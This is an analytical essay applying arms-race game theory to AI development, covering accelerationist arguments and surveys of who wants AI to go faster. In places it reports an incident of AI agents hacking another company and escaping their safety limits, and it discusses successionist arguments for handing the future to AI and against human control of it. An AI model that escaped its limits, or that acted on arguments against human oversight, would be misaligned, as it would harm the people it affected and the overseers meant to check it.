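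One group's interest in the race does not establish what the government wants, because other groups may want an agreement, so what matters is who could block a treaty. *The Illusion of Progress, 1956* recounts that Stassen called his January 1956 package a compromise, but Dulles and the Joint Chiefs complained that they saw no compromise in it. A historian who read only Stassen's papers would think that the United States was racing reluctantly, rather than unconditionally as the Joint Chiefs' papers alone would suggest.

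### Classifying earlier arms races

Downs and colleagues avoid part of this problem by ranking each participant's preferences separately and then combining the rankings into games. They leave out the game of chicken because a player in it gives way to a rival that keeps racing, so it cannot explain an arms race in which both sides keep building. They draw their examples from arms races that did not end in war. They take a list of eight such races from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, ranging from the Anglo-French race of 1840–1866 to the Soviet-American one.

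Three of these races ended in the year of a treaty limiting navies: Argentina and Chile in 1902, Japan and the United States in 1922, and Britain and the United States in 1930. Unless someone forced them to sign, these countries by then preferred the treaty to continuing the race. They may have had Deadlock preferences earlier and changed their minds as costs rose, so we can't infer from a treaty at the end of a race what the parties wanted at the beginning.

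Downs and colleagues compare unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to slow an arms race. They show that even a purely defensive step can slow a race or speed it up, depending on how much the enemy wants the weapons. Suppose one side builds defences that make each enemy weapon 10% less effective. The enemy now needs about 10% more weapons, at about 10% more cost, to achieve the same effect. If it settles for 10% less effect, it builds as many weapons as before. It builds more if it settles for only 5% less, and fewer if it settles for 15% less.

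A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how an internal document can give away a ranking its author never wrote out. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author compared three outcomes:

- If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost.
- If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off.
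- If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before.

The memorandum's author concluded that Britain should build its railway. Jervis points out that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. By the memorandum's own reasoning, having no railways would leave Britain just as safe as having two, and richer. This puts R (neither side builds) above P (both build), so Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt and could have gained from an agreement that the memorandum did not consider. A historian would be wrong to take this omission as a sign of Deadlock.

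### When each side misjudges the other

The psychologist Scott Plous argued that the superpowers had made a similar mistake about each other. In what he called a perceptual dilemma, each side likes mutual disarmament best and most fears disarming while the other arms, but believes its rival would most like to arm alone. Each side's real preferences fit the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), but it thinks its rival ranks T first, as in a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock. A rival with either of those preferences would arm whatever the other side did, and the best response in a stag hunt is then to arm too. Both sides therefore behave as they would in Deadlock, although each would stop if it knew what the other wanted.

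Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, drew on a survey of the United States Senate, a survey of people standing in for Soviet political elites, and a review of American and Soviet declarations. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, added surveys that asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted. He accepted that a prisoner's dilemma had described much of the Cold War reasonably well, but thought a perceptual dilemma had become the better description.

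Plous's evidence shows what people believed about the superpowers better than it shows what Soviet and American leaders wanted. The Australian and Israeli politicians were outsiders, he used stand-ins for Soviet leaders, and the senators had a reason to present themselves as favoring peace. Declarations are even weaker evidence of what leaders wanted, since the 1955 record shows officials weighing how an offer would look to the world. Plous and Evangelista could both be right, because senators in the 1980s may have wanted something that the Joint Chiefs of 1955 did not.

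Plous's remedy was a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. In a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) reported an experiment comparing a strategy of matching the other side's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation and matched them afterwards. Evangelista is sceptical of GRIT, a similar strategy of small unilateral concessions, because it treats leaders' mistaken beliefs as the obstacle. He thinks the obstacle in 1955 was that the United States did not want the agreement.

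A temporary concession can help show whether a rival has stag hunt or Deadlock preferences, because a Deadlock rival would keep building. When both sides are building, a stag hunt player with R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 loses 1 by holding back for a month. If its rival also has stag hunt preferences and responds, the player gains 2 more from each further month of mutual restraint than it would from racing. If that restraint would last five months, the concession is worthwhile when the chance of a response is above 10%. This assumes that falling behind for a month is not fatal, which may be false near the end of a race that one side can win outright.

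### Applying the tests to private firms

Historians could check the American position in 1955 because governments keep records and eventually release many of them. The State Department may not omit anything from its published record to conceal a defect of policy. Even so, Wilson's memorandum took 34 years to come out in full. Private firms have no comparable duty to publish their internal debates. Outsiders mostly learn about those debates through lawsuits, official investigations and leaks, which tend to reveal documents that help one side of a dispute. Executives who expect a lawsuit may also be careful about what they write down.

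A firm's reaction to a concession is easier to observe, provided its rival concedes in public. If a firm says it would slow down once its competitors agreed to outside inspection, then asks for something else when they agree, outsiders can see that its conditions have changed. A refusal to sign a joint agreement is harder to interpret, because competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree to hold back a product. A better test is whether the firm would support a government rule binding all the competing firms.

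Ownership and pay can show who inside a firm gains from a race, much as budgets did inside the Pentagon. Investors may profit from mutual racing while safety staff want a halt, but neither group necessarily decides. If the founder holds most of the votes, the founder's private preferences matter more than anyone else's. Those preferences may never appear in an archive.

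## Published arguments for acceleration

Since 2022, accelerationists have published manifestos, essays and interviews arguing that AI should advance faster. They write to persuade, and several of them run or invest in AI companies, so their statements warrant more caution than a secret memo would. But the reasons they give often suggest how they would rank mutual restraint and an all-out race, which a company's files might never reveal.

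Published arguments for acceleration seldom compare a halt by one country with a halt by all. Most argue against slowing down, or against regulators, without distinguishing between the two. Neither of the accelerationist movement's two best-known texts discusses a treaty that every party would be certain to keep.

### What the texts imply about a mutual halt

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published in an online newsletter. Both names are pseudonyms, and Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the technology company Extropic. In a conversation in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that e/acc's founders had bonded over their dislike of AI safety advocates and others who "seek to control our lives".

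Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue from physics that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture more energy. They hold that life, intelligence and capitalism are all products of this tendency, and that people should speed it up. Their practical argument is that many competing experiments will do better than any central plan. They base this on Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which links the rate at which a population's average fitness changes to how much its members differ in fitness.

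On this reasoning, one company that holds back does little harm because the others keep experimenting, but a halt that everyone keeps would end the experiments. R is therefore the lowest of the four payoffs on this view, below even S, which is the same ordering as the ideological racer's, described earlier. Beff Jezos and bayeslord don't draw this conclusion themselves, but it seems hard to avoid.

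Verdon was still making his case in 2026, when he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* Buterin advocates "d/acc", which means accelerating carefully, with an emphasis on defensive and decentralized technology. The announcement, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, lists as one topic whether slowing AI down is "realistic or even desirable". Only the question of desirability is about Deadlock, because somebody who finds a slowdown desirable but unrealistic is a reluctant racer.

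Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), comes closest to answering the treaty question. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) includes the line "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". "Any" covers an agreed halt as well as a unilateral one, so on a literal reading he would refuse the treaty. But much of a manifesto is slogans, and Andreessen does not say what he would do if he thought the risk of catastrophe was 10%. His firm still promotes the text, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026).

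Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, is harder to classify. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and recommends decentralized cooperation. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes decentralized cooperation as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. A world authority that banned AI would be centralized control, but an agreement that developers reached among themselves might count as decentralized cooperation. Sutton is now a developer too, having co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

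### Delay costs lives and growth

Andreessen's case against delay starts from deaths that better technology could prevent, including those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He says that blocking AI that would have saved the victims is a form of murder. He also argues that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth and that societies which stop growing eventually collapse. If he is right, a halt does harm even when everyone keeps to it, which lowers R.

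About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay leads to about 6 million deaths that it would have prevented.

Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value and everyone else gets the rest. If this held for AI, losing the race would be less bad, which would raise L and so the level of risk at which an actor still prefers racing to halting. But the estimate covers ordinary innovation, and a company or country that used superintelligence to dominate its rivals might share much less.

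Anyone who counts the deaths from delaying AI also has to count the deaths that haste could cause. With eight billion people alive, a one-year halt that leads to 6 million deaths still saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, a one-year halt has to lower that chance by 0.75 points, and a ten-year halt by 7.5. These figures ignore future generations and count all deaths equally, regardless of how much longer each person would have lived. Someone who believes that delay is deadly can therefore still sign a treaty if it is short enough or makes AI enough safer.

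An accelerationist can reply that restrictions rarely stay short. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should wait until its makers can show that it is safe. A one-year pause on AI might likewise last for decades. This is a better argument than the charge of murder, but it concerns the length of a halt, and a treaty that expired unless renewed would address much of it.

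### The danger is small or speculative

Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can count each delayed cure as a loss and see almost no benefit from delay to offset it. This belief lowers p, which raises the payoff from mutual racing. Andreessen's manifesto contains little argument that catastrophe is unlikely. He lists "existential risk" among the names of what he calls a campaign to demoralize society, and declares that people will always be the masters of technology.

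Marc Andreessen makes a more specific case in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). He thinks that utopians and doomers both overestimate the pace of change, because eight billion people live in a messy world. Fortune (2026) describes a similar disagreement over jobs. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, sorts participants in that debate into the alarmed, the patient and the excited, and Fortune puts a16z among the excited. The alarmed and the excited make different predictions about how fast AI will progress, how quickly firms will adopt it and whether new jobs will appear in time, and evidence could settle much of this disagreement.

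A more careful essay appeared in 2025 in Palladium, an American magazine. Its author thinks that people who expect superintelligence within five or ten years are relying on the intuitions of experts who happen to agree with them. Stating the forecast as a probability distribution doesn't help, the author argues, because the distribution also has to be justified. The author still rates the premises behind the fear of extinction from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven".

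Not knowing when superintelligence will arrive is a poor reason to estimate the risk as low. In the model used earlier, an actor who put the risk at 2% refused a halt, while an actor who put it at 6% wanted one. Someone with no basis for a forecast has no basis for choosing between these figures. The evidence has also changed since the essay appeared. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites OpenAI agents that hacked another company in 2026 as proof that current systems can escape their safety limits.

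Accelerationists can answer that an incident people noticed and stopped is far from a catastrophe. They can also argue that critics of any technology can imagine a disaster that has not yet happened, so critics of AI should have to describe how this one would come about. Sutton thinks fear of AI is partly a product of politics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). That may explain why some people are afraid, but it isn't evidence about whether their fear is justified.

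Slow change also weakens the argument that delaying AI causes deaths. If hospitals take years to adopt a new system, delaying its development by a year causes fewer deaths in that year. Andreessen's case is therefore less convincing if he claims both that AI will change the world slowly and that every month of delay is deadly.

The Palladium essay also argues that slowing down would not make developers more careful. Its author complains that advocates of a pause can't explain why a slower industry would make wiser decisions, except for the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to wait for advances in human intelligence. Developers could reply that a few extra months let them test a model they would otherwise have released. Even if a pause only postpones the same race with the same risk, anyone who expects that race to be a net loss should still want the pause, because a later loss is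 better than an early one. The argument produces Deadlock only for people who already expect to gain from racing.

### AI successors would be a good outcome

Successionists dispute the value of the catastrophe (D). Sutton's argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast has four premises:

- No government or consensus controls humanity as a whole.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
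- The most intelligent agents will in time gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable. His first premise rules out a reliable worldwide halt, so the argument cannot show whether he would want one. His attitude to succession is better evidence. He considers the present state of the world "pretty bad" and is open to change. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people can choose to see AI systems as offspring and be proud of them.

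He also objects to keeping AI under control once it exists. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves is unethical. This argument counts against a permanent human check, so it lowers R in the delegation version of the game. It does not count against a halt in development, because a halt would create no such systems.

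Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, replied that kinship is not enough. He argued that Nazis were human, yet nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Similarly, he said, someone unhappy with tsarist Russia would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered. Patel suggested giving AI systems sound values, as parents do with their children.

Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over nuclear weapons or governments, and that humanity should not feel entitled to the future because it was here first. He asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel doubted there were, but said this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton accepted that succession could turn out badly and said that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because an AI that escaped human control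 and took power would impose the change. A successionist who insists on consent has to count that outcome as a loss and may want a halt if it is likely enough.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. Some people worry that intelligent successors might feel nothing, but Jezos and bayeslord think such "zombies" would lose out in evolution to conscious beings. However, evolution favors whatever reproduces, and bacteria and grass have thrived, apparently without consciousness.

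A reader objected to the *Notes*' appeal to the "will of the universe" by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her body's nutrients will feed younger life. The example shows that a process can be natural without being good. Beff Jezos and bayeslord would say that humans would never have evolved if every species had feared its successors. That gives people a reason to be glad that earlier species did not stop evolution, but it does not give the eight billion people alive now a reason to accept their own deaths.

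Successionists also have reason to go slowly if they want humanity's successors to be conscious, kind or curious, since a rushed project might produce something worthless. Successionists are in Deadlock if they don't mind what the successor is like, or trust competition to select a good one, as Beff Jezos and bayeslord do.

Wolf Tivy, formerly of Palladium, goes further. According to il Giornale's *Illuminismo oscuro* (2026), he announced a conference in California for August 2026 to present his "xeno-humanist" philosophy and promised to declare war on the human race. Earlier that year he held a gathering in San Francisco with Nick Land, an English philosopher whose view of capitalism influenced both the *Notes* and Andreessen's manifesto. Andreessen is not a successionist. He wrote that the machines "work for us", and in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026)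 he argues that AI will expand human capability rather than replace it.

### Regulators will err, be captured or gain too much power

Andreessen borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that no central planner can have the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among the people in it. Beff Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators use simple models of a chaotic system, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below it. Both arguments are reasons to assign a lower R to mutual restraint as a real institution would deliver it, even if it would be attractive in theory.

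A halt requires much less knowledge than a planned economy, though. An inspector who counts chips in a data center does not need to know what anything should cost. Markets are also bad at protecting people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and an AI catastrophe would mostly harm those people. But somebody would still have to set the limit and decide when to lift it, and could get both decisions wrong.

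Another fear is that regulators will serve the companies they are meant to control. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes Andreessen's account of meetings with Biden administration officials. He says they told him that AI would belong to two or three big companies working closely with the government, and that he should not fund AI start-ups. He says he is paraphrasing part of this account, and as an investor in start-ups, he stood to lose from such a policy.

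Large companies can dominate an unregulated industry too. In a September 2026 post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI already had a duopoly at the frontier. He was arguing against giving the two companies the rules they wanted, but by his account the concentration arose without those rules, and a longer race might increase it. Accelerationists can reply that a better competitor can more easily displace a company that leads because of its products than one whose lead is legally protected by a license.

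The Palladium essay is more concerned with the state. It predicts that if campaigners persuade the American government that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, the government will develop it for military purposes, so an attempt at mutual restraint would end in a military race. Governments do sometimes agree to limit weapons they value, as they did in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, although they kept their navies. This prediction is about how an attempted halt would turn out, so it does not show whether the essay's author would want a halt that worked.

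### When distrust of regulators amounts to Deadlock

A person can want everyone to stop and still reject every institution that could enforce a halt. With the values used earlier and a risk of 6%, mutual racing is worth −1.64 and a halt with harmless enforcement is worth 0. If enforcement does harm worth 1, by weakening competition or strengthening a surveillance state, this person will accept the halt, but if it does harm worth 3, they will refuse. At a risk of 20%, mutual racing is worth −14.8, so they would accept much more harmful enforcement. At 2%, they would reject even harmless enforcement because they would prefer racing to a halt, so distrust of regulators would not be the obstacle.

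In practice, distrust has the same effect as Deadlock when every available enforcer would do too much harm and the parties would not restrain themselves without one. A person at 6% who expects harm of 3 from any regulator will race alone and oppose each treaty on offer, as an unconditional racer would. But a new kind of enforcement could win over this person, though not someone who objects to the halt itself.

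| Objection | Enforcement that might meet it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules favor large companies | A cap that applies only to the largest training runs | Large companies would lobby over the level of the cap |
| Regulators know too little | A fixed limit on hardware that lapses unless renewed | Better algorithms could make the limit useless |
| A new agency would become too powerful | Inspectors from rival countries who check each other's data centers | Each government would still need power over its own companies |
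| Any body able to stop AI everywhere is too dangerous | None | The objection applies to every effective enforcer |

People who hold the last objection may fear AI, but they are still in Deadlock in practice unless they come to fear it more than they fear the enforcer.

Sacks does accept some forms of discipline. He argues that companies already face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it wise, and said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. But he rejected both suspending antitrust law to let them form a cartel and creating a regulatory approval process that overrides product liability.

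His plan could work if both companies had stag hunt preferences and trusted each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, little besides liability would stop them from cheating, and liability is least likely to deter developers who think AI is safe. According to Homeland Security News Wire, AI companies will probably behave more like Boeing than like the scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference, because they are commercial rivals rushing for profit. The scientists helped keep DNA research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

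Asking critics who distrust regulators to describe an enforcer they would accept can help test whether that distrust is sincere. A critic who opposes licensing but would support a cap on the largest training runs has given some evidence of sincerity. A critic who finds a new fault in each proposal may be using regulators as an excuse, much as the Joint Chiefs may have used their list of conditions for the Soviet Union. But that critic may also have seen several bad proposals, so one refusal is not enough to tell.

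### The argument that a rival country would win

Many people who oppose a slowdown argue that if the United States stops, China will win. This supports only the claim that racing against China is better than restraining alone (P > S), which reluctant racers also accept. It is not a reason to refuse a reliable treaty that also binds China, because such a treaty would remove the fear of losing.

Accelerationists often combine the argument about foreign rivals with other arguments. Near the end of his list of beliefs, Andreessen wrote that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals, making everyone worse off". In its introduction to a conversation with him, a16z blamed regulation for slow growth since the 1930s, then warned that Chinese open-source models were only months behind and that the regulatory response could decide "which country wins". Sacks raised several objections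 unrelated to China before mentioning that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

The arguments differ in how much they depend on China. If China signed a restraint agreement and inspectors could catch any cheating, an official whose only argument was China would have no reason left to refuse. Andreessen would still have one, because he claims that any deceleration causes deaths. Sacks would still object to a cartel and to an approval regime, but he has said that he would support the companies if they chose to slow down.

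The argument about China is also hard to reconcile with the figure Andreessen takes from Nordhaus, that 98% of a technology's value goes to people other than its creators. If so, Americans would get much of the benefit of Chinese AI. They would have reason to fear a Chinese victory only if China used AI for power instead of selling it, and the 98% figure would then be a poor guide to how Americans would fare.

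Chris Hyams (2026), a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, claims in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that accelerationists switched their argument to China because they knew that "delay is murder" would lose them votes. He offers no direct evidence of this motive, and he sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. He also writes that Andreessen described people who ask for safety as enemies, but the manifesto says that its enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

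His factual points are stronger. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and notes that the American government has reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China while warning of a Chinese threat. He adds that Chinese firms advance largely by distillation, training their models on the output of more powerful American ones, so they would probably slow down if American firms did. That would reduce the disadvantage to the United States of restraining alone, but only for a while, because a follower that is months behind can keep copying until it catches up. After that, it would have to make its own advances with less computing power.

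## Surveys of who wants AI to go faster

A few manifestos can show why some people want faster AI, but surveys give a rough idea of how many agree. About a third of AI researchers want faster progress, while about 2% of American adults think AI is moving too slowly. These figures come from questions about speed, though, not about whether people would support a halt that everyone was certain to keep.

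### What AI researchers want

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In October 2023 it emailed authors from six of these venues. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. Of the respondents, 675 answered a question about what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". AI Impacts told them to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally".

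AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The response rate was 10%. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports the new answers on pace in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), but does not split the "faster" answers into two groups.

| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
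|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 34% for both "faster" answers |
| Much faster | 15.6% | |

In 2023, "faster" led "slower" by 3.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 675. If the same proportion of respondents answered the question in 2024, about 380 people did, and the fall in support for faster progress from 38% to 34% could also be due to chance. The rise in "much slower" is harder to explain by chance.

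This question is more useful than most polls on speed because respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would apply to all projects. Someone who only fears that a rival will get ahead has no reason to answer "faster", because the rival would speed up too. Anyone who answered "slower" probably prefers some form of mutual restraint to the present pace (R > P).

How many of the other respondents prefer racing to restraint depends on how hard developers are already racing. If developers are going as fast as they can, people who chose the current speed also prefer the race to a slowdown. Together with those who wanted faster progress, they made up 65% of respondents in 2023 and 63% in 2024. If developers are already holding back a good deal, the current speed is itself a kind of restraint, and only those who wanted faster progress prefer racing: 38% in 2023 and 34% in 2024.

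Even these smaller figures could be too high, because "AI progress" can include progress in making AI safe. Portfolio reports that 72% of the 2024 respondents wanted more safety research. The figures could also be too low, because someone whose favorite pace is "somewhat slower" may still prefer the present race to a complete halt, and would then refuse a treaty to stop even though they would sign one to slow down. The answers also don't show who would race alone, since respondents had to assume that every project changed speed together.

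### High estimates of risk without support for slowing down

Many researchers who put the risk of catastrophe well above 4.3%, where an actor in the earlier model starts to prefer a costless halt, did not ask for slower progress. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Only 34% wanted AI to slow down. Even if the 3% missing from the reported pace answers all wanted slower progress too, at least 14% of researchers gave a risk of 10% or more and did not choose a slower pace. (This assumes that the people who answered the two questions had similar views.)

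These researchers may think that a slowdown would have too many downsides or would not reduce the risk. They may also expect benefits much larger than the model's 10. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 64% of respondents to the 2023 survey saw some chance of both extremely good and extremely bad results from AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

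Researchers may also give catastrophe a substantial probability without thinking about it much. Portfolio describes a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry mainly about privacy or misinformation.

A smaller, more recent poll found somewhat more support for slowing down. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favored slowing or stopping. This figure probably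 comes from the same poll, with those who wanted a complete stop included.

A sample of 103 has a margin of error of more than nine percentage points, so the difference from AI Impacts' 34% could be due to chance. Cybernews also surveyed a wider group, including people who had contributed only to papers that weren't peer-reviewed. Its results again show that wanting a slowdown is compatible with optimism, since 48.5% of respondents expected AI to be fairly good or very good for humanity in the long run.

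### What the American public wants

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and published the full distribution of responses in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*.

| AI is advancing … | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Too quickly | 63% |
| At about the right pace | 19% |
| Too slowly | 2% |
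| Not sure | 16% |

About 100 people in the sample therefore said that AI was advancing too slowly, though some of them may have misread the question or clicked at random. Later polling found similar results. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents in an Economist/YouGov poll published in May said AI was moving too fast.

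Comparing Pew's 2% with the researchers' 34% exaggerates the gap. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and did not ask people to imagine every project changing speed together. A researcher could also think the current pace is about right and still feel more optimistic if progress were faster. But wording can't explain the whole gap. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults.

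Many people who want AI to slow down also distrust regulators. In the February survey, 67% of adults distrusted government regulation of AI and 59% distrusted the companies, according to The Next Web (2026). Since 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, at least 30% must have held that view and also distrusted government regulation.

Some of that 30% may fear that regulators will become too powerful, and might oppose any treaty. Others may fear that regulators will be weak, slow or too friendly to the industry. These people could welcome a strict treaty, so it would be a mistake to count everyone who distrusts regulation as an opponent of restraint.

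A poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, came closer to asking about rivals. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that 65% of Americans polled wanted US companies to pace AI development even if China did not agree to a common speed. Taken literally, this answer means they would rather restrain alone than have both sides race (S > P). That preference fits chicken or Harmony and is the opposite of the one in standard Deadlock. But some respondents may have taken "pace" to mean only reasonable care, and NDTV does not give the question's wording.

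### Why decision-makers may differ from these groups

Few of the people in these surveys decide how fast a laboratory works or whether a country signs a treaty. AI Impacts samples researchers who have published papers, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it uses. The heads of those companies may differ even more from the people surveyed. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of forecasts about AI, the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of leading laboratories did.

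Senior researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were only modestly less likely than respondents overall to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share was 57.8% among all respondents, 56.3% among those with more than 10,000 citations, and 48% among those with at least twenty years in their field. However, being highly cited does not give a researcher control over a company's training runs.

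How people come to run AI companies could matter more. Suppose 34% of researchers want faster progress, and they are twice as likely as other researchers to run a laboratory. They would then make up 51% of laboratory heads. Worried people may also leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, said that the builders of AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to NDTV. If he is right, many builders are reluctant racers, but their share will fall if the worried ones keep leaving.

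Even a small share of unconditional racers could prevent a halt. If any one of ten developers could block it, and each had an independent 2% chance of being run by an unconditional racer, the chance of at least one such developer would be 18%. If each had a 34% chance, the chance of at least one would be 98%. Knowing the preferences of the few people who could block an agreement is therefore more useful than knowing a survey average.

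Government decisions raise the same problem. American adults can influence a treaty through their votes, but legislators and officials would negotiate it, and they hear from companies and the armed services as well as from voters. American opinion doesn't show what officials in Beijing want. Views vary by region even among researchers at the same venues. Grace and colleagues found that those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. These forecasts don't show whether the researchers want AI to come faster or slower.

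### A survey question that would measure Deadlock

A pollster who wanted to measure Deadlock preferences would have to state both sides of the choice and remove the fear that others will cheat. The question to a developer could read:

> Which of these two futures would you prefer for the next five years? In Future A, every developer in the world, including yours, builds more capable AI as fast as it can. In Future B, no developer builds anything more capable than today's best systems, and inspectors catch any cheating immediately without causing harm in other ways. Now suppose that every other developer has stopped and will not restart for five years, whatever you do. Would you want your own organisation to continue or to stop too?

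Developers who choose Future A and would continue alone are unconditional racers, while those who choose Future B are reluctant racers. Replacing "developer" and "organisation" with "country" would make the questions suitable for officials.

The pollster should then vary the terms. Putting a named agency in charge of the inspectors would show how much of the opposition comes from distrust of regulators. Offering a slower pace or a cap on the largest training runs instead of a halt would show whether a person objects to any restraint or only to a complete stop. Respondents should also be asked why they chose as they did, since a person who fears losing five years of medical progress might accept a one-year halt.

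Careless answers are a serious problem when the group of interest is small. Suppose 3% of respondents are unconditional racers, and everyone else would race alone but prefers Future B. If 5% of answers to the first question are slips, 7.7% of respondents will look like unconditional racers, and nearly two thirds of those will have slipped. Asking the question again with the futures in the opposite order would remove almost all of these misclassifications if the slips were independent.

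The most important people to survey are the heads of the leading AI companies, the founders and investors who could overrule them, and the American and Chinese officials who could accept or block a treaty. There are too few of them for a conventional poll, and their anonymity would be hard to guarantee, so a trusted interviewer would have to question them one at a time and compare their answers with the laws they support. Lab employees are a larger group and would also be useful to survey, provided the pollster drew a random sample. The signers of an open letter, such as the employees' letter of 2026, are not a random sample because they chose to sign.

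Executives who hand decisions to AI agents need a different pair of questions. Adoption figures can't separate a manager who fears falling behind from one who prefers the agents' decisions, because both buy the same software. Asking for their reasons may not help much either. "To stay competitive" could mean that rivals left the manager no choice, or that she was pleased to cut costs before they did. A better question would be:

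> Suppose a rule required every company in your industry to have a person review each important AI decision, with enough time and authority to refuse it, and no company could evade the rule. Would you support it, or would you prefer that AI systems made these decisions at every company without review? If your competitors kept this review but you could drop it, would you?

An executive who would drop the review has Deadlock preferences about delegation if they would also oppose the rule, but is under competitive pressure if they support it.

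### How much estimates of risk change

An unconditional racer can come to want a treaty if it raises its estimate of the danger, but not because of news about its rivals. AI Impacts has three times asked similar samples of researchers the same question about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| Survey | Mean risk | Median risk | Even chance that AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
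|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15.7% | 5% | By 2060 |
| 2023 | 16.2% | 5% | By 2047 |
| 2024 | 18.3% | 10% | By 2042 |

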